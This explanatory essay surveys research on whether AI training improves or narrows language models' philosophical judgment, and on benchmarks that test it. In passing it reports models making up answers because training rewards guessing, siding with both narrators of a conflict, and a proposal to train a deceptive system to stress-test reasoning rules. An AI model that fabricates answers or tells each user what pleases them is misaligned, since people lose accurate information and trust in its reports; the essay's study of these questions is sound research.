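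The remaining reason is that training can discourage models from admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training therefore favours guessing, however poor the odds. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. A grader could remove this incentive by deducting a point for each wrong answer, since guessing would then raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. One worry in the essay is that the habit could spread to questions whose best answer is "it depends", "nobody knows" or "the question is confused". Philosophers give all of these answers, and a model rewarded for always committing itself might stop giving them. Nobody seems to have measured whether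 this happens. The complaints about chatbots that won't take sides suggest the opposite habit, so a finished model may have both, learned at different stages of training.

The essay acknowledges several difficulties with the proposal. Developers mix the stages of training together, so there may be no clean copy from just before RLVR. Research also requires a model to sustain a long argument and check its steps, and RLVR contributes a lot to those abilities. Much of the lost variety may be suppressed rather than gone, because people can recover some of it by taking many samples or asking for several answers at once. The author suggests that one model might generate ideas and a more rigorous one criticize them. As far as the author knows, nobody has compared checkpoints on philosophical work, so the proposal is still a hypothesis, though it has a plausible mechanism.

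### Whether skill carries over from checkable fields

Training in mathematics and code might also make a model better at philosophy. A model that has learned to notice unjustified steps in a proof should find some of them in an argument about personal identity. This is most plausible for the parts of philosophy that a reader can check.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves this kind of reasoning. The index combines three tests of reasoning on questions that have to be settled mostly by argument. The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and RLVR became central to training leading models over about the same period. But developers also changed their data and other methods, so the trend doesn't show which change caused the improvement.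 Cooper and colleagues still expect models to do worse on tasks that nobody can verify, because current training relies heavily on reliable feedback.

One of the three tests, DTBench, covers Newcomb's problem and related cases, where an agent's choice gives evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. A question with a correct answer might ask what a given decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it favours the act that would be the best evidence of a good result, while causal decision theory recommends taking both because it favours the act that would cause the best result.

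When Oesterheld and colleagues first released the questions in 2024, they found that more capable models leaned further towards evidential decision theory. Newer models show the same pattern. Across all the models tested, the correlation between scoring well on the questions with correct answers and rejecting causal decision theory is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on the questions with correct answers, where random guessing would score 40%.

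Most decision theorists take both boxes, and they presumably know what each theory recommends, so a preference for one box need not reflect clearer thinking. A committed two-boxer could answer all 407 questions correctly. Among Anthropic's leading models, the preference for one box is as closely related to release date as to capability, so anything else that changed between models could be responsible. Later models may have trained on more text by one-boxers, or on text from other models that already took one box.

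The label "evidential" is also too specific. Evidential decision theory gives the same answers to most of the attitude questions as functional decision theory, which tells agents to choose as if they were deciding the output of a procedure that their copies and predictors also run. When asked a hundred times which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory every time. The best-known defenders of functional decision theory belong to the rationalist movement whose views Freeborn recognised in the models' answers.

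An experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, demonstrates that training can change such a preference without offering any argument. The researchers had the model play a game against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get one point each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the other loses one. The researchers took a group of the model's answers to the same prompt and scored each by its average result against the rest. If a share *c* of the others cooperate, then

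cooperating earns 2c − 1, and defecting earns 2c.

A player always scores one point more by defecting, although a group ends up richer if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Training therefore favoured answers that followed causal decision theory. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say in the abstract that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way.

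The researchers designed the game to produce this effect easily, and commercial training would probably produce a weaker one. Even so, the game had clear outcomes and a correct scoring rule, and the skill that carried over from it included a contested philosophical position. The scoring rule favoured defection whichever decision theory is true, so the rewards don't show that the position is an improvement, though two-boxers may think it is.

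### Choosing ways of reasoning by their record

Carl Shulman's proposal tries to carry over methods of reasoning without carrying over conclusions by accident. He set it out in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. It has four steps:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other political side.
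2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions with known answers, and keep a small, simple set that does well.
3. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen them until it fails.
4. Apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman takes his example of a rule with a good record from science. About half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before the results are in, and he says those studies hold up about as well as their stated statistics imply. A reader can reasonably trust the next such study without being able to check it. Requiring the set of rules to be small stops anyone from building the desired answers into the rules.

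A harder test would be to give a system only what people knew in 1900 and see whether its rules lead it towards quantum mechanics. Shulman points out that history provides few independent tests like this, since a model that learns the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons. With so few tests, a set of rules could do well by luck. If a hundred sets of rules guessed at random on twenty yes-or-no questions, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got fifteen or more right.

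The guest post for Forethought calls this arguably the most promising plan and suggests that the competing systems might differ in traits such as how much weight they give to intuitions and how much they value simplicity. It also gives the main objection, that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about the rest. For example, physicists have done well by preferring theories with few principles. A system that learned this preference from physics would tend to favour utilitarianism, which has one basic principle, over theories with several independent duties. But the success of simple theories in physics doesn't show that morality is simple. Two systems could also do equally well on every checkable question and still differ on how far to trust the intuition that it is wrong to frame an innocent person, because no result in physics or forecasting depends on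 that intuition.

The post replies that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI system's philosophical answers are right. A reader commenting at Forethought questions that reply but accepts that we would lack this assurance. The reader has a point, because even the best available plan can leave us with little reason to trust its results. The plan should work best on philosophical errors that resemble errors elsewhere, such as wishful thinking or bad statistics. Shulman notes that moral disputes have often depended on false factual claims, as when opponents of women entering a profession said that women didn't want to.

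### Philosophers as graders

Another proposal in the Forethought post uses philosophers' judgment directly. Philosophers would grade models on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers would train the models to get better grades. The improved models would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. The plan relies on graders being able to recognise philosophy that is somewhat better than what they can write themselves.

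It also relies on each generation passing on the right standard. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones. After ten generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' grades would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Some of that drift might be improvement, since the later graders are supposed to be better judges, but the original philosophers would struggle to tell improvement from error. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* warns that training against an AI judge pulls a model towards the judge's existing views, which would bring back the narrowing in a different way.

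The post suggests running several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. Convergence would be more convincing if the ladders started with philosophers from different traditions and models trained on different text. The post also concedes that the ladders might never converge, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well. In that case, grading could still improve philosophical judgment, but it wouldn't settle which position to hold.

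### Being able to do philosophy and being disposed to

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith distinguishes two things a developer might want: a model that can do the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and a model that is disposed to do it when it matters. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and is a lead author of its constitution, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

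He thinks sufficiently advanced systems will probably get the capability by default, because a system better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy. He therefore worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it. A system might know exactly how thoughtful people would extend the concept of manipulation to a new way of influencing them, but act on a different concept.

The distinction between having an ability and using it fits much of what post-training does to present models. A model that surveys five theories of free will and declines to choose may be able to assess them but have learned not to. Yue and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics, where base models could solve many problems that they seldom solved on the first attempt. The researchers could confirm this ability by checking the successful attempts. But if a model never gives a good assessment of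 free will in conversation, a philosopher has to find a request that produces one and then recognise that it is good.

Carlsmith calls the philosophy he has in mind "human-like" because he doubts that every philosophical question has an objectively correct answer. For example, how people like us tend to extend our moral practices may partly determine whether those practices, properly extended, allow medical experiments on pigs. If he is right, practice in mathematics would not be enough, since mathematics contains little information about those tendencies. Imitation matters more in philosophy than in chess because the written corpus contains a great deal of this information. But people differ in how they would extend their concepts, so a developer would still have to decide whose reflection to follow.

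He suggests training more on good examples of people applying a principle to an unfamiliar case they actually face than on the theoretical arguments in academic papers. He also thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other work that relies on argument. People can test a long-range forecasting method on shorter forecasts or on older ones whose results are known. In ethics, they can study how opinion changes and where it settles, but they would still have to ask whether the settled opinion is right.

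## How philosophical judgment in a model can be tested

A test of philosophical judgment has to give the model an argument and ask how good it is. The examiner also needs some basis, other than an answer key, for calling one assessment better than another. Asking about the philosophical literature tests the model's memory. A model trained on that literature can probably name both characters in Gettier's story about the ten coins, state the definition of knowledge he attacked and list the best-known replies. Surveys of models' opinions record which positions a model ends up with, but not how well it weighs arguments.

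### Agreement with trained readers

One way to test a model's philosophical judgment is to compare its reading of a text with that of trained people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* compared ten recent models with three law-trained readers. The texts were the opinion of the Court and a dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. The readers answered fourteen questions about each of the 220 opinions, such as whether it interprets the law by its wording or its purpose, and could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say".

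On average, two readers gave the same answer 69.08% of the time. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, so researchers often use a corrected measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' κ was 0.474, which implies that chance alone would produce about 41% agreement and that the readers were a little under halfway from that level to perfect agreement. The leading models agreed with the readers almost as often as the readers agreed with one another.

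The questions that were hard for the readers were also hard for the models. The readers agreed least, at 50.8%, on whether an opinion favours treating everyone identically or correcting for disadvantage, and the models agreed with them only 48.2% of the time on that question. Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when one reader disagreed with the other two than when all three agreed, and most often when all three differed.

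The readers always saw the opinion and the dissent together. The researchers tested the models with and without the dissent, and every model agreed with the readers more when it had both texts. The paper attributes this to matching the readers' conditions. The dissent may also help by drawing attention to what the majority took for granted.

This is good evidence that models can identify which legal philosophy a text expresses, which a model would need to do to express the views of every school. But nobody asked the readers or the models whether an opinion was well argued. Asking the three readers which opinion in each pair had the better argument would have been closer to a test of judgment.

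Even then, agreement would be hard to interpret. Suppose readers answer yes-or-no questions that have correct answers, and each reader is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. Two readers will agree on 68% of the questions. A model that is always right will agree with each reader 80% of the time, but with enough readers, so will a model that has only learned to predict the majority's answer. If the readers share a mistake, a model that repeats it will score higher than one that corrects it.

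### Marking the reasoning

Philosophical reasoning can be graded without knowing the right answer, as when lecturers mark essays on free will. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria, which total 23,018.

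The researchers checked whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For thirty dilemmas, one group of experts wrote strong answers arguing for one course of action, and another group wrote strong answers arguing for the alternative. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. For these thirty dilemmas, at least, the marks seem to depend on the reasoning and not on the position.

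Fourteen models from 2025 then worked through 500 of the dilemmas, and another model marked their written reasoning. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but 47.9% of those on weighing considerations against one another. (These figures are averages of the individual models' scores. The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Weighing was the weakest of the five areas, which fits the earlier argument that philosophers' writing contains less corrected practice at weighing than at spotting errors.

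However, the score partly measures how much a model writes down. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and in three families of models the smallest one scored highest. The researchers therefore added a stricter version, the score per 1,000 characters. A reasoning trace that earns 50 marks in 2,000 characters gets 25, while one that earns 70 in 5,000 gets 14, but the first isn't obviously better philosophy. For commercial models, the researchers usually had only a summary of the reasoning.

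*MoReBench* also includes 150 dilemmas that models had to reason through under a named theory. The models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for utilitarianism and 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics, even though virtue ethics had a narrow lead among the surveyed philosophers. A model's skill at arguing within a theory therefore need not match the theory's popularity. The paper suggests that this skill may depend on the amount of text about each theory, but the criteria for virtue ethics may also have been harder to meet.

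### Telling a good objection from a bad one

A model can meet many such criteria by listing the considerations that philosophers usually mention. Noticing that a particular objection fails is harder. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, test this by having models rate objections that people have already rated. The dataset contains 951 objections to 442 short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the mind and politics. The ratings cover how central the point under attack is, how successful the attack is, whether the objection's claims are correct and how clear it is, and include an overall score from 0 to 1.

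One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another objection is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1. The two objections sound similar, but a rater can tell which is better without a view on whether facts can support moral conclusions. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9 and called it devastating.

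To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of objections to the same text. If a model puts a pair in the wrong order, its penalty is the difference between the human scores. Reversing a 0.95 and a 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.9, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gives only 0.02. A tie gets half the penalty of a wrong order. Random ratings averaged a penalty of 0.173. GPT-5 did best, with 0.080, a little under half the random average. Some small models did no better than guessing.

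More capable models were generally better raters, but *MoReBench* found almost no correlation between its scores and scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or code. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. Rating an objection requires a verdict on a given argument, while a model can earn marks in *MoReBench* by spelling out steps that a larger model may take without writing them down. Extended reasoning before answering made little consistent difference to the ratings. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to these subjects.

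People were somewhat better than the models at predicting one another's ratings. On 209 objections that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on a combined measure, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so newer models may have closed this gap.

The raters also tested how much they could agree. Four of them independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, under instructions to change a rating only for a reason and not just because others disagreed. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong an objection was although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which supports treating judgment as separate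 from position. One of the three remaining disputes was about how compelling a certain intuition is, and the raters' own positions probably did affect their scores there.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that objections written by models in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and that long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Sceptics can therefore argue that a model could get a good score by recognising who wrote each objection. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version with 763 objections, all written by people, which removes part of this clue. It compares the same model's ratings before and after a stage of training, using the same instructions each time. Researchers could use that method to find out which stages improve judgment. A still better test would use only pairs like the two about Aunt Dahlia, where the good and the bad objection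 have the same style and length.

Nearly all the ratings of record come from one person, Cooper. A model that matched her perfectly would have learned her judgment, including any blind spots.

### Advice that people prefer

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with the column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on fifty dilemmas and judged the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings of how nuanced the advice was did not differ significantly.

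An earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a similar result. According to *The Psychologist*, 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations and tended to rate the AI-written ones as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the AI faced weaker competition than in the later study. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

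These studies measure readers' impressions of advice, as the word "perceived" in the title of the Appiah study indicates. The raters could not check which advice was correct. If they could reliably recognise the better moral argument, a survey of the public would settle many philosophical disputes. Raters may also prefer advice because it is kind, well organised or close to what they already think, whereas a good adviser sometimes has to tell people that they are in the wrong.

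Models are often poor at judging conflicts impartially. One test gives a model both sides of the same everyday conflict, each told by the person on that side, and counts how often it sides with the narrator both times. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a small Google model did so 45.3% of the time. If both verdicts are about who was in the wrong, they can't both be right. Yet each narrator might be pleased with the answer, and a rater who sees only one version can't detect the inconsistency.

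The preference for GPT-4o still shows at least that hundreds of people did not find its advice shallow or offensive next to a professional philosopher's. Researchers could learn more by having an editor rewrite both sets of advice in one style, then asking philosophers to grade them without knowing the source.

### Stable answers

Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent without knowing the right answer to a dilemma. If a model says that a doctor should not report a colleague, and also says that she should not refrain from reporting him, at least one answer is wrong. A related test checks whether models share people's tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder examined omission bias and the effect of wording in yes-or-no questions, and reported that language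 models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making.

No theory justifies changing an answer because of the grammar of the question or the order of the options, so doing this is stronger evidence of poor judgment than omission bias is. A model that treats killing as worse than letting die may be applying a respectable theory, since many deontologists hold that view.

Stable answers can still be bad. A model that always recommended the cheapest option would be perfectly consistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show how far stability and quality can diverge in practice. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic literature. The model wrote eight answers at a time, compared every pair for the quality of their arguments and learned from the results, so it was its own judge. It had some ability to judge arguments. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs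 of short arguments that people had rated. When it reached the same verdict regardless of which argument came first, it picked the one people preferred 78.5% of the time.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with both narrators of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
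| Picked the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became much less sensitive to order, but its moral judgment did not improve on any of the other three measures. It also used "must" and "should" more often, gave fewer reasons introduced by "because" and made fewer concessions. Sceptics would predict these changes in style, because the training rewarded arguments that sounded decisive. The result is a reason for caution about this kind of training, but it doesn't prove that the training has to fail, since a larger model with a better judge might have done better.

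Consistency is also easy to produce. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced verdict changes to 2.1%. With the same examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

### Whether good arguments move a model more than bad ones

A good judge should change its mind in response to good arguments but not bad ones. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured whether, and how much, arguments change a model's answers. They took 107 disputed questions from Britannica's ProCon website, along with human-written arguments for each side. They worded each question neutrally and asked it first without arguments, then with a balanced set, with three arguments against one, or with only one side's arguments. Five models answered the full set, and four others answered the ten questions on which those five disagreed most.

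Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether historic statues should come down were evenly split when it was given no arguments. When it was given only arguments for removal, all its answers favoured removal, and when it was given only arguments against, 97.2% opposed it. Llama 3.1 405B's answers always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, when the model was given only arguments against the law. When one argument in favour was included among several against, 6.7% of its answers opposed the law.

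Triedman and Shmatikov varied the number of arguments and the balance between the sides but not the quality of the arguments, so their results can't show whether the models responded to strong arguments or to the presence of any arguments at all. Some findings suggest the latter. With no arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it stopped declining once it was given some, even when they were evenly balanced. The health insurance example shows that models don't just count arguments, but the single argument may have prevailed because it was strong or because it brought back a view the model already favoured.

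Another reason for doubt is that ProCon summarises well-known debates, so most of its arguments had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Someone who had already weighed an argument shouldn't move from an even split to near-certainty on hearing it again. The models may instead have treated the documents as instructions about what to say, which is often what a user wants from a model that summarises search results.

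An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model either a strong or a weak argument for the same side, matched in length and tone. Let the sensitivity to quality be

(shift after the strong argument) − (shift after the weak argument)

If the strong argument moves a model by 40 percentage points and the weak one by 38, the model is responding almost entirely to the presence of an argument, whereas a shift of only 5 points from the weak one would show that quality matters. Many of the texts from Cooper and colleagues suit this test because they have several objections with different ratings. The arguments should also be new to the model, since a large shift could otherwise come from what philosophers said about them in its training data.

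### A model whose reading stops before an advance

Researchers can't easily rule out that a model is recalling answers from its training data. In another part of the Supreme Court study, models received only the facts of a case and its central question and had to predict a justice's answer. Their answers matched the Court's actual ruling 90.88% of the time, although the models were told not to use the outcome. Always giving the more common answer would have matched 57.27% of the rulings. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* concludes that the models mostly recalled the decisions.

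Researchers who want unfamiliar arguments could use papers published after a model's training ended, but philosophers won't yet know which of those papers are important. Philosophers know which older advances are important, but every current model has been trained on text about them. Researchers could avoid both problems by training a model only on text from before a known advance. For example, a model trained on text up to 1962 could not have seen Gettier's 1963 paper attacking the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

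The researchers could ask the model for objections to the definition, or give it Gettier's objection among others and ask which is strongest. Producing the objection is limited evidence of judgment. If the model produces a case like Gettier's once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including one, and researchers who know what to look for will find it. So the model should also rank its own attempts. If it usually ranks the Gettier-like cases highest, it has recognised their value without help from anyone who knows the history.

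For the recognition test, the researchers could mix Gettier's objection with nine others from the period, all rewritten in the same style. A model that guesses will put Gettier's first one time in ten, so a single success means little. If five advances are tested this way, a model that guesses will get three or more right less than 1% of the time. One of the five could be Saul Kripke's argument, from his 1970 lectures, that some necessary truths can be discovered only by experience.

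A further check uses an altered version of Gettier's case, which can keep most of the original wording. In the original, Smith's belief that the person who will get the job has ten coins is true only by luck. In the altered version, the employer has told Smith that he will get the job, and Smith has counted the coins in his own pocket. He reaches the same conclusion but now knows it, so the story is no longer an objection to the definition.

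The four views then lead to different expectations:

| View | Rank of Gettier's objection | If the model writes as a different philosopher | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns every school | High or low, depending on the speaker | The ranking changes a lot | Some speakers notice the difference |
| It averages the positions of its authors | Middling, since the definition had respected defenders | The ranking hardly changes | Slightly lower mark |
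| Imitation builds latent skill | At or near the top | The ranking hardly changes | Much lower mark |
| It learns only the manner of philosophy | No better than chance once the styles match | The tone changes, but the ranking still follows style | Same mark |

The prediction for latent skill depends on how the skill arises. If a model surpasses the authors it learned from only by cancelling their individual errors, there is no particular reason to expect it to find an objection that none of them had thought of. To find one, it would have to combine things that different authors knew. It might still recognise the objection when shown it, because philosophers before 1963 were already good at checking whether an example fits a definition.

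Because philosophers accepted Gettier's objection quickly, a model that puts it first could be predicting their approval rather than judging whether the objection is sound. But to predict their approval of an argument nobody has seen, the model must separate it from the many objections that would not impress them, which takes much of what we mean by judgment. Predicting approval and judging soundness give different results for arguments that convinced people and later failed. Kempe's 1879 proof about map colouring was accepted for eleven years, so researchers should learn more if they also give it to a model trained only on text up to 1878. If the model approved of Kempe's proof as readily as it approved of sound ones, it might be predicting readers' approval without seeing whether those readers were right.

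Keeping later philosophy out of the training text would take care, because reprints of old books often have modern introductions and scanned documents can have the wrong date. Training the model to be an assistant on answers written today would also teach it what people have learned since, so researchers might have to use the base model and compare the probabilities it gives to different verdicts. The older text may also already contain some of the advance. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, and so has a true belief that isn't knowledge. A model that had been trained on Russell would have less to work out for itself.

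A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because far less text survives from before 1963 than from the years since, and a model trained only on the earlier text might be weak at everything. The researchers would need to test it on arguments whose faults philosophers had already found by 1962, again changing the details so that it could not pass from memory alone. If it passed that test but missed Gettier's point, the sceptics would have better evidence than they have now.
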